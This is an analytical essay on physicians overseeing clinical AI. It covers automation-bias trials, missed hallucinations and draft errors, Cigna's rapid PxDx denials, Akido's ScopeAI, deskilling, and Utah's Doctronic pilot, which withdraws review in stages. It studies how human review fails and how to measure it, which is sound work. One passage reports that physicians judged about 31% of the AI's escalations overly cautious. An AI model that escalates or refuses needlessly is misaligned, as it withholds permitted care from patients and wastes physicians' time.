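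Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result is the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to advice from machines. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's wrong hunch may also lead a physician to a worse diagnosis.

The trial can't rule out that physicians would follow wrong advice from a colleague just as often, because all the planted errors came from an AI. A third group could have received the same advice under a colleague's name. If that group followed it as often, there would be little reason to call the effect automation bias.

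The physicians also may not have reasoned badly. An adviser who is usually right deserves some trust, and anyone who trusts one will occasionally follow mistaken advice. Automation bias in the strict sense requires disregarding evidence against the advice. The physicians in the trial had to list the findings against each diagnosis, and those lists might show whether they had noticed such evidence, but the main score combines the lists with the rest of their answers.

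Some evidence supports the opposite view. *Black Box Warning* quotes aviation researchers who found that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information. If that holds for physicians, wrong advice from an AI would misinform them and make them less likely to check it. Fluent, confident text might make this worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested that directly.

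The two views lead to different remedies. If physicians are especially prone to trusting machines, a clinic should teach them about AI's failures, label its output and warn them not to trust it too much. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, such warnings don't address the cause and could make physicians reject good advice along with bad. It would be better to use measures that work against any misleading information, such as forming an opinion before reading the advice, ordering a test, or asking a second physician who hasn't seen the advice. Making the advice more accurate would also help.

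The evidence leans somewhat towards the second set of remedies, whichever view of the cause is correct. Explanations from the AI have mostly not helped. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians usually failed to improve their answers after a biased response from a model, and reading the model's reasoning didn't help. Ashoo points out that a model's explanation is more generated text and not necessarily a record of how it reached its answer. A reviewer who checks a wrong answer against the model's explanation is still relying on the same source.

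### False statements in medical text

A physician in the Qazi trial could reach the right diagnosis without noticing that the AI was wrong. A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 measured detection by having junior clinicians in simulated encounters identify hallucinations, or false statements, in medical information that GPT-4o had generated. According to Ashoo, they caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians caught none.

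The 13% of clinicians who caught no false statements may not have been less careful than the rest. If every clinician had the same 15.8% chance of catching each false statement, the share who caught none of *n* statements would be 0.842^*n*, so chance alone would produce the 13% if each clinician saw about 12. If they saw many more, the result would suggest that some clinicians were hardly checking at all. Ashoo does not say how many each clinician saw.

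Physicians were also no better at detecting errors when the clinical stakes were higher. This is more worrying than the low average, because catching dangerous errors is the best reason to keep a reviewer who makes some good drafts worse. In the earlier example of an AI that missed 20 emergencies in 1,000 cases, a physician who corrected half of them removed 100 units of harm and added about 20 minor errors worth one unit each. If she caught only 15.8%, she would remove about 32 units and still add 20. She would do more harm than good if fewer than about 60% of those 20 errors were missed emergencies and the rest were minor.

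Ashoo acknowledges that the simulation tested junior clinicians, not experienced attendings. But the low figure is less surprising given how much work checking can involve. Ashoo divides it into three steps: confirming that a cited source exists and contains the claim, then that the model interpreted the source properly, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. The first step may take only a minute, but the last can take as long as answering the question without AI.

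### Errors in draft messages to patients

An experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, also in *npj Digital Medicine*, is closer to what g-AMIE's overseers do, because the participants had to review drafts and send them. Twenty practicing PCPs from the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a misspelled drug name
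- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a test in which 20 physicians each reviewed four AI-drafted messages containing errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft without changing a word, so 28 to 36 of the 80 drafts reviewed were sent unedited.

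PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed the errors in two thirds of the erroneous drafts, or about 53 of the 80. Excluding the drafts sent unedited, physicians changed something in roughly 17 to 25 of these and still sent the mistake. A clinic that measured oversight by counting edits would have recorded all of those edited drafts as careful reviews.

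Only one physician corrected all four errors. At most seven caught any given error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis, which could have killed the child. One message is weak evidence, but the result fits the finding that higher stakes don't make people more alert.

Afterwards, 18 of the 20 said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use. Physicians' satisfaction with a system is evidently a poor guide to whether they catch its mistakes, which is a reason for caution about the good ratings g-AMIE's overseers gave the experience of reviewing its cases.

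### Why g-AMIE's overseers may have done better

Vedadi and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion, that their overseers could consistently correct g-AMIE's confabulations. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Their finding was qualitative, with no measured detection rate, and the confabulation rate implies only about seven affected cases. An overseer who catches 65% of errors would catch all seven about one time in twenty. Because nobody planted the errors, the count also leaves out any that everyone missed.

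g-AMIE's overseers had a clear advantage because they could check a confabulation against the transcript. Physicians in the message experiment had to know the current guidance to catch the outdated vaccine advice, and had to recognize a pattern that the draft ignored to catch the ketoacidosis. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This would also explain why g-AMIE's overseers corrected invented details but still approved some plans that lacked a needed escalation. It doesn't explain why at least 13 of the 20 physicians in the message experiment missed a misspelled drug name, which is easy to see.

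Seniority may also have helped. g-AMIE's overseers had a median of 12 years' experience, while the clinicians who caught 15.8% of hallucinations were junior. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest data on experience, from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

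| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced group, but its accuracy still fell by 37 points. The participants in the message experiment were also practicing physicians, not trainees, and they missed most of the errors. Seniority can therefore be only part of the explanation.

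Time explains little of the difference from the Qazi trial, because physicians there had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and a g-AMIE review takes about 12 minutes if the earlier estimate is right. Time may explain more of the difference from the message experiment, since physicians rarely spend as long on a portal message as on a consultation.

Researchers could settle much of this by planting errors in g-AMIE's notes. Some would contradict the transcript, such as an invented allergy. Others would be errors of judgment, such as a wrong dose, a missing referral or a failure to ask a necessary question. If overseers caught the first kind but missed the second, a clinic would know that the cockpit protects patients against false summaries but not against bad judgment.

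### What newer models change

None of the models in these studies is current in late 2026.

| Study | Source of the advice | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Planted by researchers |
| Hallucination study | GPT-4o | False statements in generated text |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI product | Planted by researchers |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout, with retrieved sources | The model's own |
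| Vedadi and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | The model's own |

The summaries of the patient-message experiment do not name the model that wrote the drafts.

Using an old model is a serious weakness in a study of how accurate physicians are with AI, because a better model would have given them better advice. It matters less in Qazi and colleagues' experiment, because they chose the planted errors themselves. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4o might well accept the same one from its successor, and may be even more inclined to if she knows the newer model is usually right.

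Newer models make fewer mistakes. Chanda and colleagues also ran CORA on several other models without physicians. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, which the models could not have seen in training, CORA answered 62% correctly with Llama-4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. Even with GPT-5, a physician would still have to catch about one wrong answer in every five.

It is less clear whether models have improved at making statements that the evidence supports. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-3.5, o3-mini and GPT-5, in which 60% to 65% of each model's statements were supported. AI drafts of messages to patients also still need checking. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians. They tested Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost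 Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The drafts often skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

Some newer systems may make their errors easier to spot. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a system built on OpenAI's o3, which uses tools and shows its steps, with a non-agentic reasoning model. Over-reliance on wrong output was 27.4% with the non-agentic model and lower with the o3 system. But the physicians were ranking several outputs, which invites more scrutiny than approving a single draft.

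Better models also make vigilance harder to measure. An overseer who spends 12 minutes on each case reviews 40 a day. If the AI errs as rarely as the one in the lung pathology trial, she sees about one error a day, and a clinic would need more than 100 working days to observe how she handles 100 errors. Someone else would also have to find those errors. The clinic could instead add one draft with a known error to her queue each day and make sure that it never reached a patient. This would produce 100 test results in 100 days, and nobody would have to search for the errors.

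## How sign-off becomes nominal in busy practice

Physicians in the planted-error experiments had only a few cases each and knew they were being studied. In a working clinic, a physician may have a hundred drafts waiting. If she signs them faster than she can check them, she is providing nominal supervision, meaning review that is documented but rarely changes a wrong decision.

Software can easily log how long a physician spends on each case and what share of cases she opens. These logs can expose nominal supervision, since a physician can't check a file without opening it. They can't rule it out, because physicians in the patient-message experiment edited many of the faulty drafts and still sent the mistakes. The most important measure is the share of wrong drafts that the physician corrects (*d* in the earlier formula). It is also the hardest to obtain, because somebody has to know which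 drafts were wrong.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

A clinic that doesn't know *d* may cite its approval rate instead. Suppose three clinics each handle 1,000 drafts, and their physicians never introduce errors into correct ones.

| Clinic | Wrong drafts | Drafts corrected | Approved unchanged | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 98% | 0 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 98% | 20 |
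| C | 200 | 20 | 98% | 180 |

Clinic A has a good AI and a perfect reviewer, while clinic C has a poor AI and a reviewer who misses nine errors in ten. A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI has improved or that the physician has stopped reading. The AI's true error rate would distinguish the clinics, but if they estimated it by counting their physicians' corrections, all three would get 2%.

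### ScopeAI in Akido's clinics

The American company Akido divides the work much as g-AMIE's designers proposed, but with real patients. MIT Technology Review described its clinics in September 2025. A medical assistant sees the patient, Akido's ScopeAI system proposes diagnoses and a plan, and a doctor approves or corrects them, sometimes without meeting the patient. The medical assistant can take a pulse or notice that someone looks pale, which g-AMIE could not, but this helps the doctor only if the observation is recorded in the file.

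Akido's founders put more emphasis on the doctor when they demonstrated ScopeAI at a technology conference. According to Web Summit's *Solving humanity's healthcare crisis means turning to AI*, a physician reviews and modifies each draft plan in real time. A doctor who reviews the plan while the patient is still in the clinic can have the assistant ask another question or take another measurement, but one who approves it that evening has only the file. Since the visits last 45 minutes, a doctor who spent 12 minutes on each review could cover nearly four visits at once, and one who spent three minutes could cover 15.

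In July 2026, Akido announced that it was expanding ScopeAI across 100 clinics, virtual care and field medicine, serving a million patients in California, New York City and Rhode Island (Pennic, 2026, *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*). In MedTech Spectrum's *Akido Builds AI-Native Health System Across 100 US Clinics*, Jocelyn Dee, an Akido physician who treats people living on the street, says that the system gets her to the real problem fast and performs the same way every time. Dee is describing a doctor who meets the patient and uses the AI during the visit, which is much closer supervision than approving a plan from a file. The consistency she praises also doesn't establish that the system is accurate, since a system can make the same mistake every time.

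Akido's best argument is that it improves access to care. It offers next-day appointments, and some of its patients have no medical chart and no fixed address, so their realistic alternative may be a long wait or no care at all. A critic could reply that the doctor's check matters more for these patients because they are the least likely to come back with a complaint or get a second opinion. The number of clinics and a doctor's praise don't show how often Akido's physicians catch a wrong diagnosis. To show that, Akido would need to publish review times and correction rates, preferably measured by researchers it does not employ.

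### Cigna's PxDx

More detailed figures on fast sign-off come from health insurance. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). It checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is on a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a physician Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a physician's review before an insurer can refuse payment on medical grounds.

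In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Spending one minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

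Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that the denials were correct.

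Cigna disputes much of this account. In a statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and said it covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and patients treated within its network should not normally receive a bill. Cigna also says it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks, and that directors review the rest and have no incentive to deny them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by Cigna members, the company's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

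The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) in that case rejected Cigna's reading of plans that promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna had read them to let an algorithm decide as long as a director "pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds per claim could not even oversee the algorithm. But he was assuming, as courts do on a motion to dismiss, that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he dismissed their separate claim for unpaid benefits. The parties were still gathering evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, and the existing schedule puts the trial in November 2027.

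Reviewing a claim is a much narrower job than diagnosing a patient. Comparing two codes with a published policy takes a director far less time than reading an interview takes a physician, so 1.2 seconds is not directly comparable with g-AMIE's estimated 12 minutes. A wrong denial is also usually less harmful, costing somebody a few hundred dollars, than a wrong diagnosis, which can be fatal. Cigna's directors saw only the claims that the software had flagged for denial, whereas g-AMIE's overseers saw every case. PxDx is still relevant to diagnostic AI because, if the reporting is right, Cigna met a requirement for physician review with physicians who had neither the time nor the records to disagree.

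### Rare errors and falling attention

Better AI can make this problem worse, partly because a reviewer finds less to correct. Suppose a physician spends 12 minutes per case and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, she corrects one error every ten cases, or every two hours. At an error rate of 2%, each correction takes 100 cases and 20 hours. At 0.2%, it takes 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, and she would probably be reading less closely by the end of them than at the start.

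Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies when an AI was helping to look for polyps. They also cite a mammography experiment in which physicians detected significantly less when they expected AI support. The mammography result is particularly relevant to sign-off because it suggests attention can fall before the AI gives any advice. But both experiments concern searching images, and reading a transcript may be different.

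### Workloads that assume fast approval

If 20 hours of a physician's time produce one correction, a manager can also see shorter reviews as an easy saving. The clinic may then schedule more patients per physician, so a physician who spends 12 minutes on a difficult case falls behind.

PxDx is an extreme case, because some of its savings depended on nearly free review. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million. The savings came to about $135 per claim, less than a conventional review would have cost. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, said that Cigna would have had to hire many more directors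 to review every denial manually.

Cigna also sent its directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Such a scorecard can reward speed without rewarding denials, so it is compatible with Cigna's statement that directors have no incentive to deny claims. But when every case in the queue arrives marked for denial, agreeing is the quickest way to clear it.

A clinic that uses diagnostic AI has a similar temptation even if it never measures speed. If each of a million patients had one AI-led visit a year, reviewing each visit for 12 minutes would take about 100 full-time physicians, while two-minute reviews would take about 17. Once a clinic has hired only 17, it can't return to 12-minute reviews without finding another 83 or turning patients away. Even in the closely supervised Boston study, some PCPs said they had no chance to read AMIE's summary before the visit.

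### Skills that fade with disuse

A physician who no longer takes histories or forms her own diagnoses may also become worse at recognizing the AI's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to find polyps during colonoscopies. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so Budzyń and colleagues could examine how doctors performed without it after getting used to it.

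The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than before the AI arrived.

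Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspects that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study was observational, and the centers' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. Doctors may simply have been rushing, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Detection rates also fell most at the centers where they had started highest, as one would expect from regression towards the mean. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

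A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. Among the experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but after its removal their adjusted rate was about the same as at the start.

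Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also detected no more with the AI than without it, and people who gain little from a tool may not come to depend on it. But three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest decline in that group.

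If the AI caused the Polish decline, regular practice without it may not preserve skills as some clinics hope. Those doctors worked unassisted in nearly half of their colonoscopies after the AI was introduced, and they still got worse. Three months seems short for experts to forget how to recognize an adenoma, so a change in attention or habits is more plausible than a loss of skill. Neither study tested physicians who had spent years approving AI-written histories. They might lose something different, such as the habit of asking about black stools when a patient has stomach pain.

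### Remedies

A clinic could measure how often a physician catches errors by planting some in the AI's diagnostic drafts. One planted error a day would take up 2.5% of an eight-hour day if the physician spent 12 minutes on it. If a physician catches half of the errors, 100 tests would measure that rate with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish that physician from one who catches a sixth. Tests might also keep physicians alert by making errors less rare, but that benefit is unproven for reviewers of diagnostic drafts. The tests can include only mistakes that somebody at the clinic thought of, and physicians may learn to recognize the planted cases.

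**Minimum review times.** A rule that each case must stay open for 30 seconds would have raised the time Cigna's directors spent on denials from 100 hours to 2,500, forcing the company to hire more directors or deny fewer claims. A minimum time does little to ensure attention, though, since a physician can open a file and look at something else. Physicians in the Qazi trial had more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong advice still misled them. Minimum times are therefore more useful for preventing impossible workloads than for ensuring good review.

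In a blind second reading, another physician diagnoses a sample of cases from the transcript without seeing the AI's draft or the first physician's decision. If each reading takes as long as a review, checking 5% of cases adds 5% to review time. The main benefit is finding errors that the first physician approved. The second reader needs more independence than blinding provides. In van Terheyden's case, another Cigna doctor repeated the mistake, and an outsider with the full record corrected it.

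Reviewing only uncertain cases could save the most time. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a warning system flags 200 cases that contain 40 of those errors. At 12 minutes per case, physicians would need 40 hours to review the flagged cases, compared with 200 hours for all of them. One flagged case in five would contain an error, which should make it easier for physicians to stay attentive. But the other ten errors would reach patients without any review.

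Choosing the right 200 is difficult. An AI's own confidence may be a poor guide, as AMIE's was in Boston. Disagreement between two different AI systems, or symptoms that could indicate an emergency, might work better. Good selection also doesn't guarantee good review. PxDx sent doctors only the small share of claims with mismatched codes, and they reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each. A clinic that adopts this approach would still need physicians to read a random sample of the unflagged cases to find out how many errors the warning system misses.

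## Utah's plan to withdraw physician review in stages

A clinic that wants to review only a sample of its AI's decisions has to decide when it is safe to stop reviewing the rest. Utah has a written plan for making this change with prescription renewals. An AI system from Doctronic questions patients who take a long-term medicine and decides whether to renew their prescription. At first, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, physicians check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and eventually only a sample.

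State and federal law don't ordinarily allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The waiver comes from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products. The Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025. The system went live in December, and the state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*.

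### What the AI may renew

Under Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients verify their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If its guidelines support a renewal, it can issue one for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. Each renewal costs $4, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

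The original list had 192 entries, including blood pressure drugs, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Office later removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, says that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the memorandum notes that kidney tests matter for patients who take it.

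The AI must refer a request to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, or symptoms suggest the drug is causing harm. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it to a Doctronic physician if they have doubts. Legion Health, which has a similar pilot in Utah, has more specific triggers. Its AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality or mania, or who is pregnant, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

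### The three phases

| Phase | Cases covered | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Originally the first 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of the first phase differ because the state changed the rule. Healthesystems reports the limit in the original agreement, the first 250 patients, while MedBound Times reports the amended limit, the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the change and adds that the Office must still approve each move to Phase 2.

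The later samples have caused similar confusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts a 10% sample in the second phase. But under the agreement, physicians review all Phase 2 renewals, and sampling starts only in Phase 3.

The amendment makes the first phase longer. The drug list in the agreement has nine groups, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If the state uses those groups, Phase 1 would cover 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250. The groups can also advance at different times, so the AI might renew cholesterol drugs without prior review while a physician still approves every blood thinner renewal.

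Phase 1 is asynchronous oversight, as in the g-AMIE study, and the renewal waits until a physician approves it. In Phase 2 the renewal goes ahead by default, and a physician reviews it afterward. This is less risky for a renewal than for a new diagnosis, because the patient has usually taken the drug before and receives at least a month's supply. A physician who notices a mistake the next day can still phone the patient. The state has said that the review must come soon after the AI issues the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline. If the review came a month later, a patient with a 30-day supply could already have taken all of it.

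### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Either the first or a second physician agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals.

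The 91% figure is more useful because counting a case as agreement if either of two physicians agrees can only raise the total. Utah's newer pilots for diagnosis and treatment require at least 95% agreement before review becomes lighter. If that rule applied to Doctronic, its AI would fail with the 91% figure but pass with the higher one.

Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong, since a cautious physician may ask for a blood test that turns out to be normal. Utah officials report in *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Doctronic analyzed the early disagreements and rated the risk to the patient "minor-to-moderate" or lower.

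Physicians considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious. The Office welcomed this caution in a new system. Unnecessary referrals are safer than unnecessary renewals, but they limit how much work the AI can save. If these rates held, physicians in Phase 3 would still handle 28 of every 100 requests and review about four to seven of the other 72. They would see roughly a third of all requests, even after the state had withdrawn as much review as it plans to.

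All of these figures rely on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, Fierce Healthcare reports. The physicians may have been honest, but their employer benefits if the pilot advances. The sample was also small. The state told the medical board that it had initiated an independent third-party evaluation, but the slides give no results from it.

An independent reviewer would still have trouble catching errors that don't show in the file. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's blood pressure drug last week because it was damaging her kidneys. The pharmacy record may still show an active prescription, and she may not realize that she was supposed to stop for good. The AI recommends a renewal, the physician reads the same record and agrees, and the case counts as a success. The Office's memorandum acknowledges this kind of gap. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not the laboratory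 results, new diagnoses or discharge notes in a full medical record.

The Office considered requiring access to such a record, or a free video visit, before any renewal. It decided against this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some patients would lose access to the service. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept the visit, and record the reason if they decline. This is a reasonable compromise on access, but the reviewing physicians may still be unable to detect some of the most serious errors.

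### What 250 reviews can reveal

Even a reviewer with the full record can find only the errors that occur in the sample. If a share *p* of renewals is seriously wrong, the chance that *n* reviewed renewals include at least one such error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the chance that the 250 renewals in the original Phase 1 would include at least one such error is 1 − 0.999^250, or about 22%. The last column of the table assumes that the physician notices half of the errors in the renewals she reviews.

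| Renewals reviewed | Chance of at least one error, if 1 in 100 is wrong | Chance of at least one error, if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | Chance that the physician notices one, if 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 22% | 12% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% | 39% |
| 2,250 | over 99% | 89% | 68% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 95% | 78% |

So 250 reviews are a good test for an AI that is wrong once in 100 renewals but a poor one if it is wrong once in 1,000. Even the lower rate matters, because an AI that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would get 100 of them seriously wrong.

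The amendment helps most with errors that can occur with any drug, such as misreading a label, because 2,250 renewals would probably include one. For a problem specific to blood thinners, only the 250 renewals in that group count, and the chance of including one is back to 22%. The cardiovascular group has about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug. Most will be for common drugs, and some other drugs may not appear.

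In Phase 3, the problem is that a fixed percentage produces few reviews when the AI issues few renewals. If it issues 500 renewals a month, a 10% sample is 50, and physicians would need five years to review 3,000. At 10,000 renewals a month, they would need three months. A minimum number of reviews per month would make the sample more informative while the service is small.

Sampling also does little to protect individual patients. With 10,000 renewals a month and one serious error per 1,000, there would be ten serious errors a month, and a 10% sample would miss about nine of them. Sampling can help the state detect whether the AI is getting worse, but most of those nine patients would depend on a pharmacist to catch the error or have to notice it themselves.

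### The dispute over the pilot

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They also argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

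The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the state could change or cancel it at any time. The department also said the board should have discussed its letter in a public meeting.

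That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, provided the physicians were reviewing carefully. It doesn't address the board's larger objection, because the plan is meant to end the review that made the pilot safe in April. The American College of Physicians directly addressed the later phases, objecting to letting an AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time.

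Doctronic's case rests on access to care. In its proposal, the company notes that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. Patients whose prescriptions run out may miss doses while they wait for an appointment, and physicians spend time on requests that are mostly routine. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem of people not taking their medicine. In its memorandum, the Office cites an estimate that links missed medication to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The AI could prevent only some of these deaths, since Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford the drug.

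The memorandum also questions whether clinicians review ordinary renewals as carefully as the board suggests. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. If ordinary renewals get so little scrutiny, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement even without a physician. But the memorandum concedes that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, and that data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. Without an error rate for ordinary renewals, nobody can say whether the AI's would be higher or lower.

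The benefits are unproven too. About three months after launch, the Office said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. It plans to measure most of the benefits in later phases. The delay is partly unavoidable, because a patient can't get a renewal in minutes while a physician still has to approve it. But the state would then relax review before knowing how much patients benefit.

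Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase 1 after seven months. The original term ended in October 2026. In its published answers, the Office says it would have to decide whether to continue the pilot, but does not report a decision, so it is unclear whether the pilot has continued or whether any group of drugs has reached Phase 2. The wider program is growing. By October 6, Utah had approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

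### When to reduce review and when to restore it

The Office says its pilots leave full supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". Doctronic's agreement only partly follows that principle. It lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no score the AI must reach. The only published number for leaving Phase 1 is 250 prescriptions. Utah's newer agreements for AI that diagnoses and treats a few conditions, such as mild acne, are stricter. An AI that starts a treatment can do more harm than one that renews it, which may justify some of the difference.

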